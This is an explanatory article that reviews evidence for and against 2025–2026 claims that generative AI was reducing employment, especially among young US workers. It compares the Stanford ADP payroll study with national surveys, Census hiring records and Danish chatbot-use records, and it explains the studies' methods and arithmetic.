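# Skeptical replies to the 2025 claims that AI was already reducing employment

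## The claim that AI was already costing young workers jobs

Economists have argued about generative AI's effect on employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2025, the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment had fallen among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Many people took this as proof that AI was already cutting jobs.

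Some skeptics looked for a break in US national data after 2022 and found none. Others pointed to Denmark, where researchers could observe which workers used chatbots and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. A third group agreed that young people were struggling to find office jobs but blamed higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Because that forecast extends to 2030, payroll records from 2025 cannot refute it, and a shortage of openings for young programmers that year does not confirm it. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, treated AI's current effects separately from the forecast in July 2026.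 As Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, McCrory wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June, though hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had softened. A month earlier, Amodei had suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

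### Payroll records and exposure scores

The Stanford payroll study uses records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. The study was revised in November 2025 and again in August 2026, and the versions differ enough that the date matters. In the latest, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that ADP's client firms employ over 26 million people. Their sample includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021, and within those firms only full-time workers under 70 whose jobs they can match to an occupation. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

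The ADP sample is useful because it is large. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey, reaches between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages. The ADP sample held between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 alone, according to the November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. That is enough to follow a group as narrow as 23-year-old receptionists month by month. But the sample is not representative of the country. It leans toward large firms and manufacturers, leaves out firms founded after January 2021, and overrepresents exposed occupations. It also shows a wider gap than national surveys do.

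AI exposure is an estimate of how far a language model could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. The study's main scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what each occupation involves, and checked the ratings against human ones. The task ratings are added up to give each occupation a score. The Stanford authors then rank the occupations and divide them into exposure quintiles, from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed). Dishwashers and plumbers are in quintile 1, cashiers and electricians in 2, registered nurses and truck drivers in 3, and lawyers and graphic designers in 4. Quintile 5 includes software developers, accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and chief executives. The score estimates what a model could help with and does not record whether anyone uses one or has lost a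 job to it.

Each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers varies widely between quintiles. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a public page that updates the results every month, the most exposed quintile (quintile 5) held 38.3% of employment in the sample in November 2022, and the least exposed (quintile 1) held 6.4%. A comparison of the two is therefore between one group of workers and another about a sixth its size.

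### How the comparison works

The underlying method is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change over time in the affected group, subtract the change over the same period in a comparison group, and treat the remainder as the effect of whatever hit only the affected group. Here the affected group is young workers in exposed occupations, the comparison group is young workers in less exposed ones, and the period starts around the release of ChatGPT.

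The subtraction depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. If the gap was already opening then, which is called a pre-trend, some of the later change may be a continuation of it. In both 2025 versions, the authors wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models spread. By August 2026 they acknowledged some divergence before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

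A second danger is that exposed young workers may cluster in firms that got into trouble for other reasons. Suppose software companies cut all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, and suppose they employ unusually many young people in exposed jobs. A raw comparison would then blame AI for the interest rate. Firm-time effects are the study's answer to this. For each age group the authors estimate, in simplified notation,

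log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

where y is the number of workers that firm f employs in quintile q in month t. The term α captures the firm's usual mix of occupations. The firm-time effect β absorbs anything that changes employment at that firm in that month by the same proportion in every quintile, whether a lost contract, a merger or dearer credit. What is left, γ, is how far employment in each quintile has moved relative to quintile 1 inside the same firms since late 2022.

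The device cannot remove a shock that hits one kind of occupation across many firms. If employers generally hired too many junior office workers after the pandemic and then corrected, γ would include that correction, and it would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

### From 13% to 19%

The August 2025 headline figure came from that regression. With data through July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. In November, with two more months of data, the figure was 16%. These percentages look slightly too large, because the regression gives declines of 12 and 15 log points, which convert to 11% (e^−0.12 = 0.89) and 14%. The 13% and 16% figures match how much quintile 1 gained relative to quintile 5.

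The August 2026 headline, 19%, is a different kind of number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the regression aside and counted heads. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles fell about 11%. In the other three quintiles it grew about 10%. Had the exposed group kept pace it would stand at 1.10 times its starting level, and it stands at 0.89:

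1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Roughly half of the 19% shortfall, then, is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young people's jobs in these occupations disappeared. There is also some risk of double counting, because a 23-year-old who cannot find work as a receptionist and becomes a nursing assistant lowers one count and raises the other. The paper found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between quintiles, but that check misses people who take the other job at the outset.

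*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the July 2025 gap at 15% by the same head count, so the gap widened by four points, to 19%, in eleven months. The 13%, 16% and 19% figures come from two different measures, so they don't show a steady climb.

| Version | Data through | Comparison, ages 22–25 | Headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
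| August 2025 | July 2025 | Quintile 5 against quintile 1, with firm-time effects | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Quintile 5 against quintile 1, with firm-time effects | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Quintiles 4–5 against 1–3, simple head count | 19% (15% in July 2025) |

On the old measure, the estimated fall for the most exposed quintile shrank. It was 11.7 log points in the first version, with a p-value of 0.02 (a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if there were no true difference). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same sample filters to the current data, the fall was 5.3 log points, with a p-value of 0.26, which is not statistically significant. Looser filters that admit smaller firms give a fall of 6.8 log points and a p-value of 0.03. The fall for quintile 4 was larger than before, at 12.8 log points against 10.5 originally. Between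 the two versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' own histories. They report that the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to these changes.

The 2025 claim was persuasive in large part because it had ruled out trouble at particular firms, but the estimate that did so has roughly halved for the occupations central to the claim. Quintile 4 now also shows a larger fall than quintile 5, the reverse of what one would expect if exposure drives the decline. The simple head count needs no modeling choices, as the authors point out, but it lacks the control for firm-level trouble that made the 13% figure persuasive.

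### Why the pattern looks like AI

The better argument that AI caused the decline rests on how several of its features fit together, starting with age, rather than on any single estimate. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% while employment of the youngest group fell. A slump in demand for accounting or customer service ought to hurt 45-year-olds too. In an occupation-level comparison without controls, employment growth for ages 22 to 25 was 19 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed (a separate calculation from the 19% headline figure). The gap was 7 points for ages 26 to 30, and about 3 points or less, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for every older group. The authors suggest that a model trained on text substitutes most easily for codified knowledge, the kind taught in schools and manuals,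 and that new graduates have little else to offer employers.

The decline also comes through less hiring. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed across all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in quintile 5 as in quintile 1, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them in quintile 5. The gap between the quintiles came from hiring. That fits firms giving junior work to chatbots and leaving vacancies unfilled. It would also fit an ordinary hiring slowdown, since a 23-year-old depends on new openings far more than a 45-year-old does, so this evidence is weaker alone than alongside the other evidence.

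The link between AI use and young workers' employment also varied with the kind of use. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over ("automation") or works through it with the model ("augmentation", or complementary use). For example, asking Claude to format a document is automation, and asking it to explain neural networks is augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered both measures and overall usage in one regression. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 2 for older workers. Augmentation had no significant relation to young workers' employment.

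The authors call this age gradient their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it probably is. But the index covers Claude's users in general, and the researchers cannot tell which ADP firms adopted AI because the firms are anonymous even to them. The occupations that rank highest on complementary use include chief executives, registered nurses and general maintenance workers, so steady employment in those occupations may be due more to demand for nurses than to how people use chatbots.

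Finally, the pattern extends beyond technology companies to workers such as receptionists and claims clerks. Employment of young software developers had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, but the 19-point lag in quintile 5 did not change when the authors dropped all computer occupations. It was 17 points when they excluded firms in information technology and computer systems design.

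### What the authors do not claim

The first of the six facts in the August 2026 version is that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Total employment in the ADP sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed quintile it grew about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so a sharp fall among some of them barely changes the total. Base pay has not diverged much, though the records omit bonuses and equity.

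"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" does not claim to have measured the effect of AI. In August 2025 it called its results consistent with the hypothesis that AI was beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers. A year later the researchers described the same facts as early, descriptive indicators, not causal estimates, and noted that the gap shrinks once they account for education. A February 2026 update had already found that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now says that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. This matters because the lines on the study's best-known charts begin to separate soon after ChatGPT appeared, and readers could easily attribute the whole separation to ChatGPT.

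ADP has a stake in the work. It supplies the data, supports the Stanford lab as a member of its corporate affiliate program, pays for an unrelated research project there, and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. Its research arm also runs the dashboard jointly with the lab. A payroll company has no obvious reason to prefer one answer over the other, and the authors disclose all of these ties. Replication is a larger problem. The authors publish occupation-level results and offer their code on request, but the payroll records are proprietary, so outsiders who want to test the claim on individual workers have to use other data.

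## National surveys and the mix of occupations

The US government's household surveys are an alternative to ADP's records. They cover the whole workforce, and anyone can download them. In October 2025, two months after the Stanford payroll study, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee looked for signs of AI's effects across the entire labor market. They published the work at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, and summarized it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*.

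### How fast the occupational mix is changing

The researchers tracked the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation. If employers were replacing people with chatbots on a large scale, the share of workers who are customer service agents would shrink and the share who are plumbers would grow. The index of dissimilarity measures such shifts by adding up the absolute changes in each occupation's share between two dates and halving the total.

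Take an economy with three occupations that employ 50%, 30% and 20% of workers. A few years later the shares are 48%, 31% and 21%. The index is

½ × (|48 − 50| + |31 − 30| + |21 − 20|) = ½ × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2 points

The total is halved because other occupations gain every percentage point that one occupation loses. A value of 2 means that 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

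The index doesn't show which occupations grew or shrank, so a boom in nursing and a collapse in bookkeeping can produce the same number. It would also stay at zero if every occupation shrank by a tenth, because each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. The Budget Lab analysis therefore also tracked the share of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure, and the exposure of the unemployed.

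Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had in similar periods after computers, and later the internet, reached workplaces. But the faster pace began before ChatGPT's release, so Gimbel and her coauthors doubted that AI was the main cause. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs held steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise.

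Computers transformed office work over decades, so a similar pace of change from AI in the first three years is compatible with a large effect later. That pace does count against the idea that AI had already brought an unusually fast upheaval. The researchers found little correlation between exposure scores and actual use of Anthropic's Claude, so a steady share of workers in "exposed" jobs may be weak evidence about the jobs where people use AI most. The Stanford study's main results depend on the same kind of scores.

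The researchers were more cautious about young people than in their headline. They said their results were consistent with early evidence that AI may be contributing to unemployment among early-career workers, but also with a weakening labor market that hurts the same workers. They wrote that their method could miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house.

Later analyses of the occupational mix found much the same thing. A 2026 Brookings review of the research found no acceleration since ChatGPT, with the mix changing at a similar pace to that in the computer and internet eras, which the review dates from 1984 and 1996. The Budget Lab updated its analysis on October 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), a short article on a small news site, the lab again found no connection between its measures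 of AI use and employment or unemployment.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, asked more directly whether workers in exposed occupations were losing their jobs. They work at the Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, and published in the same month as the Stanford study. Their main exposure score predates ChatGPT. The researchers who created the score surveyed about 2,000 online gig workers on how closely various uses of AI related to the abilities that jobs require. Genetic counselors and financial examiners rank near the top, while dancers and construction helpers rank near the bottom.

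Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or switching to less exposed occupations at a higher rate than before. Industries that employ many exposed workers kept growing. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment was rising slowly for both the exposed and the less exposed.

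Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results varied a little with the choice of exposure score. Three of their five scores showed no detectable difference in unemployment, while two showed a small relative rise for the most exposed workers between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 ratings that the Stanford study uses, and about 0.3 points with another set of ratings from a language model. But the choice of score cannot explain the whole disagreement with the Stanford study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their payroll analysis with five alternative scores, including Eckhardt and Goldschlag's preferred one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile still fell by 10–13%.

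Exposed workers also tend to be better educated and better paid, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag stressed. Less educated workers usually lose their jobs first in a slowdown, so an equal rise in unemployment would be worse for exposed workers than it sounds. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal extended the series in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 points in the original analysis to 0.08. Unemployment has still not risen faster among exposed workers, but the 2025 finding is less reassuring now that the margin is so small.

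Unemployment may also be a poor measure of an effect that works through hiring. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and no exposure score. A graduate who gives up on accounting and waits tables counts as employed.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 growth path, and attributed the shortfall to people firms never hired. That estimate depends on assuming that pre-pandemic growth would have continued. The 700,000 figure is a plain count, but it starts soon after the post-pandemic hiring boom, and the researchers named the end of that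 boom as a possible cause.

### What a national average can hide

Defenders of the Stanford result have a simple answer to the calm national figures: young workers, less than a tenth of the ADP sample, are too few to move them. In November 2022 about 57% of those aged 22 to 25 worked in the two most exposed quintiles, where their employment then fell by about 11%. As a share of everyone's employment, the fall is at most

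0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, spread over more than three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew about ten times as much. Even if one adds the growth that the exposed group missed, which brings the shortfall to 21% of its starting size, the result is about 1.2% of all employment.

The index of dissimilarity would show even less, because it groups everyone in an occupation together regardless of age. If a company hires two fewer junior accountants and two more experienced ones, the occupational mix does not change. Something like that happened in the ADP sample, where exposed occupations gained mid-career workers and lost young ones.

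So the steady national figures and the Stanford finding can both be right. The same arithmetic would hold if rising interest rates had caused the fall, and it also limits the size of the claimed effect. A loss of 0.6% of employment over three and a half years matters a good deal to the young people affected, but it is far from mass unemployment.

Looking only at the affected group in the CPS does not help much. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, and its employment estimates by age for such occupations commonly change by 20% or more from one month to the next. Swings that large could easily hide a real 20% decline, and could also create a false one.

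### The graduates of summer 2026

Recent college graduates are a larger group, and defining them by education can include people who have never had a job. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree, no higher degree, and were no longer studying. They focused on June through August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They argued that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible.

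Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young college graduates in summer 2026. The rate followed the usual seasonal pattern, rising in June and then starting to fall, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young workers without a degree. They then also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but had not searched for one in the past four weeks. Adding these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 still did not stand out. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work was more available.

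The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, drew a similar inference from a longer period. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment had risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates were considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect graduates to fare worse.

The summer 2026 result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford claim, because Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, and the Stanford gap was already 15% in July 2025. Their baseline would include part of any decline that had been building since 2023. Their group also mixes majors, so including philosophy and nursing graduates makes any trouble among computer science graduates harder to detect.

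Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, dealt with the second problem by comparing majors. They looked up which occupations recent graduates of each major had entered before language models spread, and scored each major by the exposure of those occupations. They then followed graduates' employment and earnings in Census Bureau data. According to the Bureau's September 2026 summary of the study, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Moves into lower-paying sectors explain part of the drop in earnings. An unemployment rate would miss those moves, so this study and Fairlie and Wu's contradict each other less sharply than their headlines suggest.

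### Testing the payroll result on a national survey

The best direct check on the ADP sample is the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly government survey large enough to divide young workers by occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two in the August 2026 version of their paper. For workers aged 22 to 25, they subtracted employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the least exposed quintile from growth in the most exposed. The difference was −0.132, or about 13 percentage points, in the ADP sample and −0.022 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to +0.011) in the ACS.

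The national estimate is a sixth of the payroll estimate and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the ADP figure lies far outside the ACS interval. Differences in who counts as a worker do not explain it either. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's records, gave a gap of −0.019.

Breaking the comparison down by sector shows where the two sources disagree:

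| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in ACS (95% interval) | Gap in ADP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −0.213 (−0.353 to −0.072) | −0.231 |
| Goods-producing industries | 20% | 23% | +0.057 (−0.023 to +0.136) | −0.037 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −0.049 (−0.142 to +0.043) | −0.109 |
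| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +0.245 (+0.104 to +0.386) | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −0.015 (−0.141 to +0.111) | −0.080 |

In professional, information and financial services, a survey independent of ADP finds a gap of about the same size as the one in the ADP data. The survey's interval is wide but excludes zero. This row is the most important for the Stanford claim because one would expect language models to affect these offices first.

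In education, health and public administration, the ADP and ACS data point in opposite directions. Much of the disagreement concerns the least exposed workers, such as cleaners and home health aides, whose numbers grew by 15% in the ADP sample and fell by 12% in the ACS. ADP also has a smaller share of its young workers in this sector than the country does, and a larger share in white-collar services, but the sector mix explains little of the disagreement. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by national shares gives an average of roughly −0.11, compared with −0.13 using ADP's own shares. Most of the difference arises within sectors, possibly because the firms in the ADP sample are not typical of their industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that some young workers moved to firms outside the sample, in which case ADP would record a loss even though the workers had only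 changed employers.

Like most surveys, the ACS gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent stands for, so that the totals match official population estimates. The Census Bureau substantially revised those estimates for 2024, mainly because it had improved its method for estimating immigration. The revision most affected the weights of people who are not the householder, the person who owns or rents the home. Among young workers, 73% of those in the least exposed quintile are not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed, and the average weight of the least exposed group fell by more between 2022 and 2024. Some of the least exposed group's apparent job losses may therefore come from the change in weights, which would make the national gap look smaller than it was.

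The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and rates across these years instead of totals. The Stanford measure is a change in totals, so the advice rules out the comparison needed here. In a rough check using unweighted counts of respondents, the gap widened from −0.022 to −0.047 for all young workers and from −0.019 to −0.042 for full-time civilian employees. In education, health and public administration, the gap shrank by 13 points but stayed positive. Weighting seems to account for about a fifth of the discrepancy with ADP. Unweighted counts are an imperfect substitute because they also change with who answers the survey.

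Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the divergence is consistent but its size appears specific to the ADP sample, and they warn against applying that size to the whole economy. In the white-collar sectors, however, the evidence supports the size as well as the direction. For all young workers, the estimate of −0.022 with published weights is too close to zero to confirm even the direction. The comparison also ends in 2024, and the gap in the ADP sample had widened to about −0.205 by mid-2026.

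### Government hiring records

Findings from a different government source are closer to the Stanford result. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, tables that the bureau builds from administrative records linking employers to their workers. The tables avoid the small samples of the household surveys but do not record occupations, so Tucker measured exposure by industry and state. Software publishing in California, for example, would be one unit.

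After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these units fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the ADP data. Greater exposure was linked to weaker early-career employment in most sectors. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the young workforce it was measured against had shrunk.

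Tucker's findings make it hard to dismiss the Stanford pattern as a quirk of ADP's clients, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. An industry contains many occupations, so the data cannot show whether firms hired fewer junior analysts or fewer receptionists, or whether the work could be automated. Tucker also found some evidence in one comparison that trends in exposed industries began to shift around the start of the pandemic, and in another attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

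Both sides have trouble explaining the timing. Tucker found that when ChatGPT appeared, replacement hiring of young workers dropped abruptly compared with that of older workers in the same industries, which a slow trend from the pandemic would not produce. But SIEPR points out that AI models could do very little in 2022. For AI to have caused the drop, employers would have had to cut junior hiring within months of the release, based on what they expected chatbots to do later.

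## Danish records of workers who use chatbots

Exposure scores and industry averages don't show who uses AI. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen asked workers directly, then linked their answers to official pay records. In May 2025, three months before the Stanford payroll study came out, they reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that AI chatbots had had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they examined.

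### Asking workers and checking their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard ran surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, each time inviting 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 people, from 7,000 workplaces, completed each survey. The respondents worked in software development, IT support, accounting, financial advice, law, HR, marketing, journalism, customer support, clerical work and teaching. The researchers chose these occupations partly by their exposure ratings, and compared people in the same occupation who did and did not use chatbots.

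Tax records supplied each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. Only about one in five of those invited completed the 2024 survey, and AI enthusiasts might have been more likely to respond. To check for this bias, the researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes attracted more people, but answers did not differ systematically with the size of the prize.

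People who take up chatbots on their own may also be more ambitious than colleagues who don't. Difference-in-differences cannot remove a pay gap that would have widened anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also estimated effects using only the differences in chatbot use that resulted from employers' policies, which individual workers don't set. By late 2024, 43% of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots and 6% had one that banned them. Similar firms often chose different policies. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained just 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations.

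Chatbot use was much more common among workers whose employers encouraged it, provided a chatbot and offered training. Of these workers, 93% had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one daily, compared with 41% and 7% of workers whose employers did none of the three.

### Small savings and no change in pay

About three-quarters of users said chatbots saved them time, but the average saving was about 3% of working hours. It ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Experiments in some of the same occupations have often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that those experiments concentrated on the jobs where chatbots help most, and that many workers lack the support that participants in an experiment get.

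*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), a retitled version of the paper, extended the end of the pay records from June to December 2024. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users. The whole premium predated ChatGPT, though someone with only a survey might have attributed it to chatbots. After subtracting the earlier gap, the researchers found no remaining difference. They also found no effect among daily users, early adopters or people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

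Economists call a result like this a precise zero, meaning that the estimate is close to zero and its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude effects above a certain size. A study with noisier data, such as the CPS counts of young software developers, can fail to find an effect simply because of the noise. The May 2025 version excluded average effects on earnings and hours above 1%. The March 2026 version covered two years after ChatGPT's launch. Its estimates still centered on zero, but the margin of error was wider, so it excluded only effects above 2%.

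The 2% limit does not rule out a small raise in pay. If employers had passed on half of the 3% time saving, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which is within the limit. The 2025 version pointed to a much smaller raise of 0.2% or less, with workers receiving only 3–7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. When the researchers asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no.

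### Young workers at firms that encourage chatbots

An effect on hiring may not show up in pay, so the 2026 version includes a test closer to the Stanford claim. Humlum and Vestergaard first recreated the Stanford charts with Danish records and found a similar pattern. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Across the exposed occupations, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8% between October 2022 and December 2024.

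They then split workplaces by whether employers encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the early-career share should have fallen further at the encouraging workplaces. It did not, and the estimates exclude a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Even if every encouraging workplace had suffered the largest fall that the interval allows, adoption would explain at most

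0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of the decline, because only 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. That is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. Total hours at the encouraging workplaces did not change detectably either, and the researchers could exclude effects above 2%.

The Danish records are good evidence against the simplest claim, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against other ways AI could have reduced junior hiring. Many people at the comparison workplaces also used chatbots, so the test compares heavier adoption with lighter adoption. And if employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, hiring would fall just as much at firms that had not adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the decline, along with wider economic conditions.

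### New tasks and changes of occupation

Chatbots did change what people did at work. Among users whose employers had taken no initiative on chatbots, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers were active. For example, legal professionals wrote rules for using AI, and teachers checked for AI-generated homework. Of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% still reported extra work because of AI.

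Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers were adapting to the technology by rearranging work instead of changing headcount. That would explain how firms could adopt chatbots quickly without any visible effect on employment, but it doesn't show what firms will do once they have finished rearranging work.

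Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest in IT support, and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of training. Chatbots may have helped people move into unfamiliar work, or those already doing such work may have been more likely to use them. The method can detect differences between users and non-users, which makes its estimates of zero effect on pay more credible.

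The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This figure probably overstates the effect of chatbots, because people often change occupation for better pay and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in theirs.

### How far the Danish result reaches

The records end in December 2024, before the spread of AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 80% of chatbot users in the survey used ChatGPT, mostly as an aid to their own work. The study therefore provides little evidence about AI's effect on employment in 2026.

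Denmark's labor institutions raise a less serious objection. Collective agreements cover about 81% of workers, which might keep pay from responding, but hiring and firing costs are about as low as in the United States. Pay-setting also varies widely within the sample. Almost all software developers under collective agreements negotiate pay at their own firm, while central agreements set most teachers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings in either occupation, though estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

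Effects on people who were never hired are harder to measure. The worker survey covered only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, which excluded graduates still looking for a first job. The workplace comparison counts everyone on the payroll, so it would pick up a drop in hiring at firms that encouraged chatbot use. But it measures only differences between workplaces and would miss a change that affected them all equally. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

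Humlum and Vestergaard argue that any shared effect was small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at 20%, and non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared as well as non-users elsewhere. In their economic model, firms that adopt chatbots affect other firms only by changing their own hiring or pay, which they had not done. These arguments are reasonable for workers as a whole but less convincing for the youngest, whose employment fell while the total stayed steady. The model also omits firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

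### American firms that advertised for AI integrators

Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) got a different result when they compared US firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, they found that junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the end of 2022. Senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. Junior employment covers entry-level and junior positions, which a data company classified from job titles, work histories and age.

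Hosseini and Lichtinger had no survey of AI use, so they inferred adoption from job ads. They searched almost 200 million ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those seeking a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted any firm that had posted at least one such ad as an adopter. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the sample, were adopters. They used LinkedIn résumés to count the junior and senior employees at each firm.

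The fall came from reduced hiring, as in the ADP sample. After 2022, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a reduction of about 80%, but they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as non-adopters and, according to the paper's summary figures, hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so the reduction was closer to 25%.

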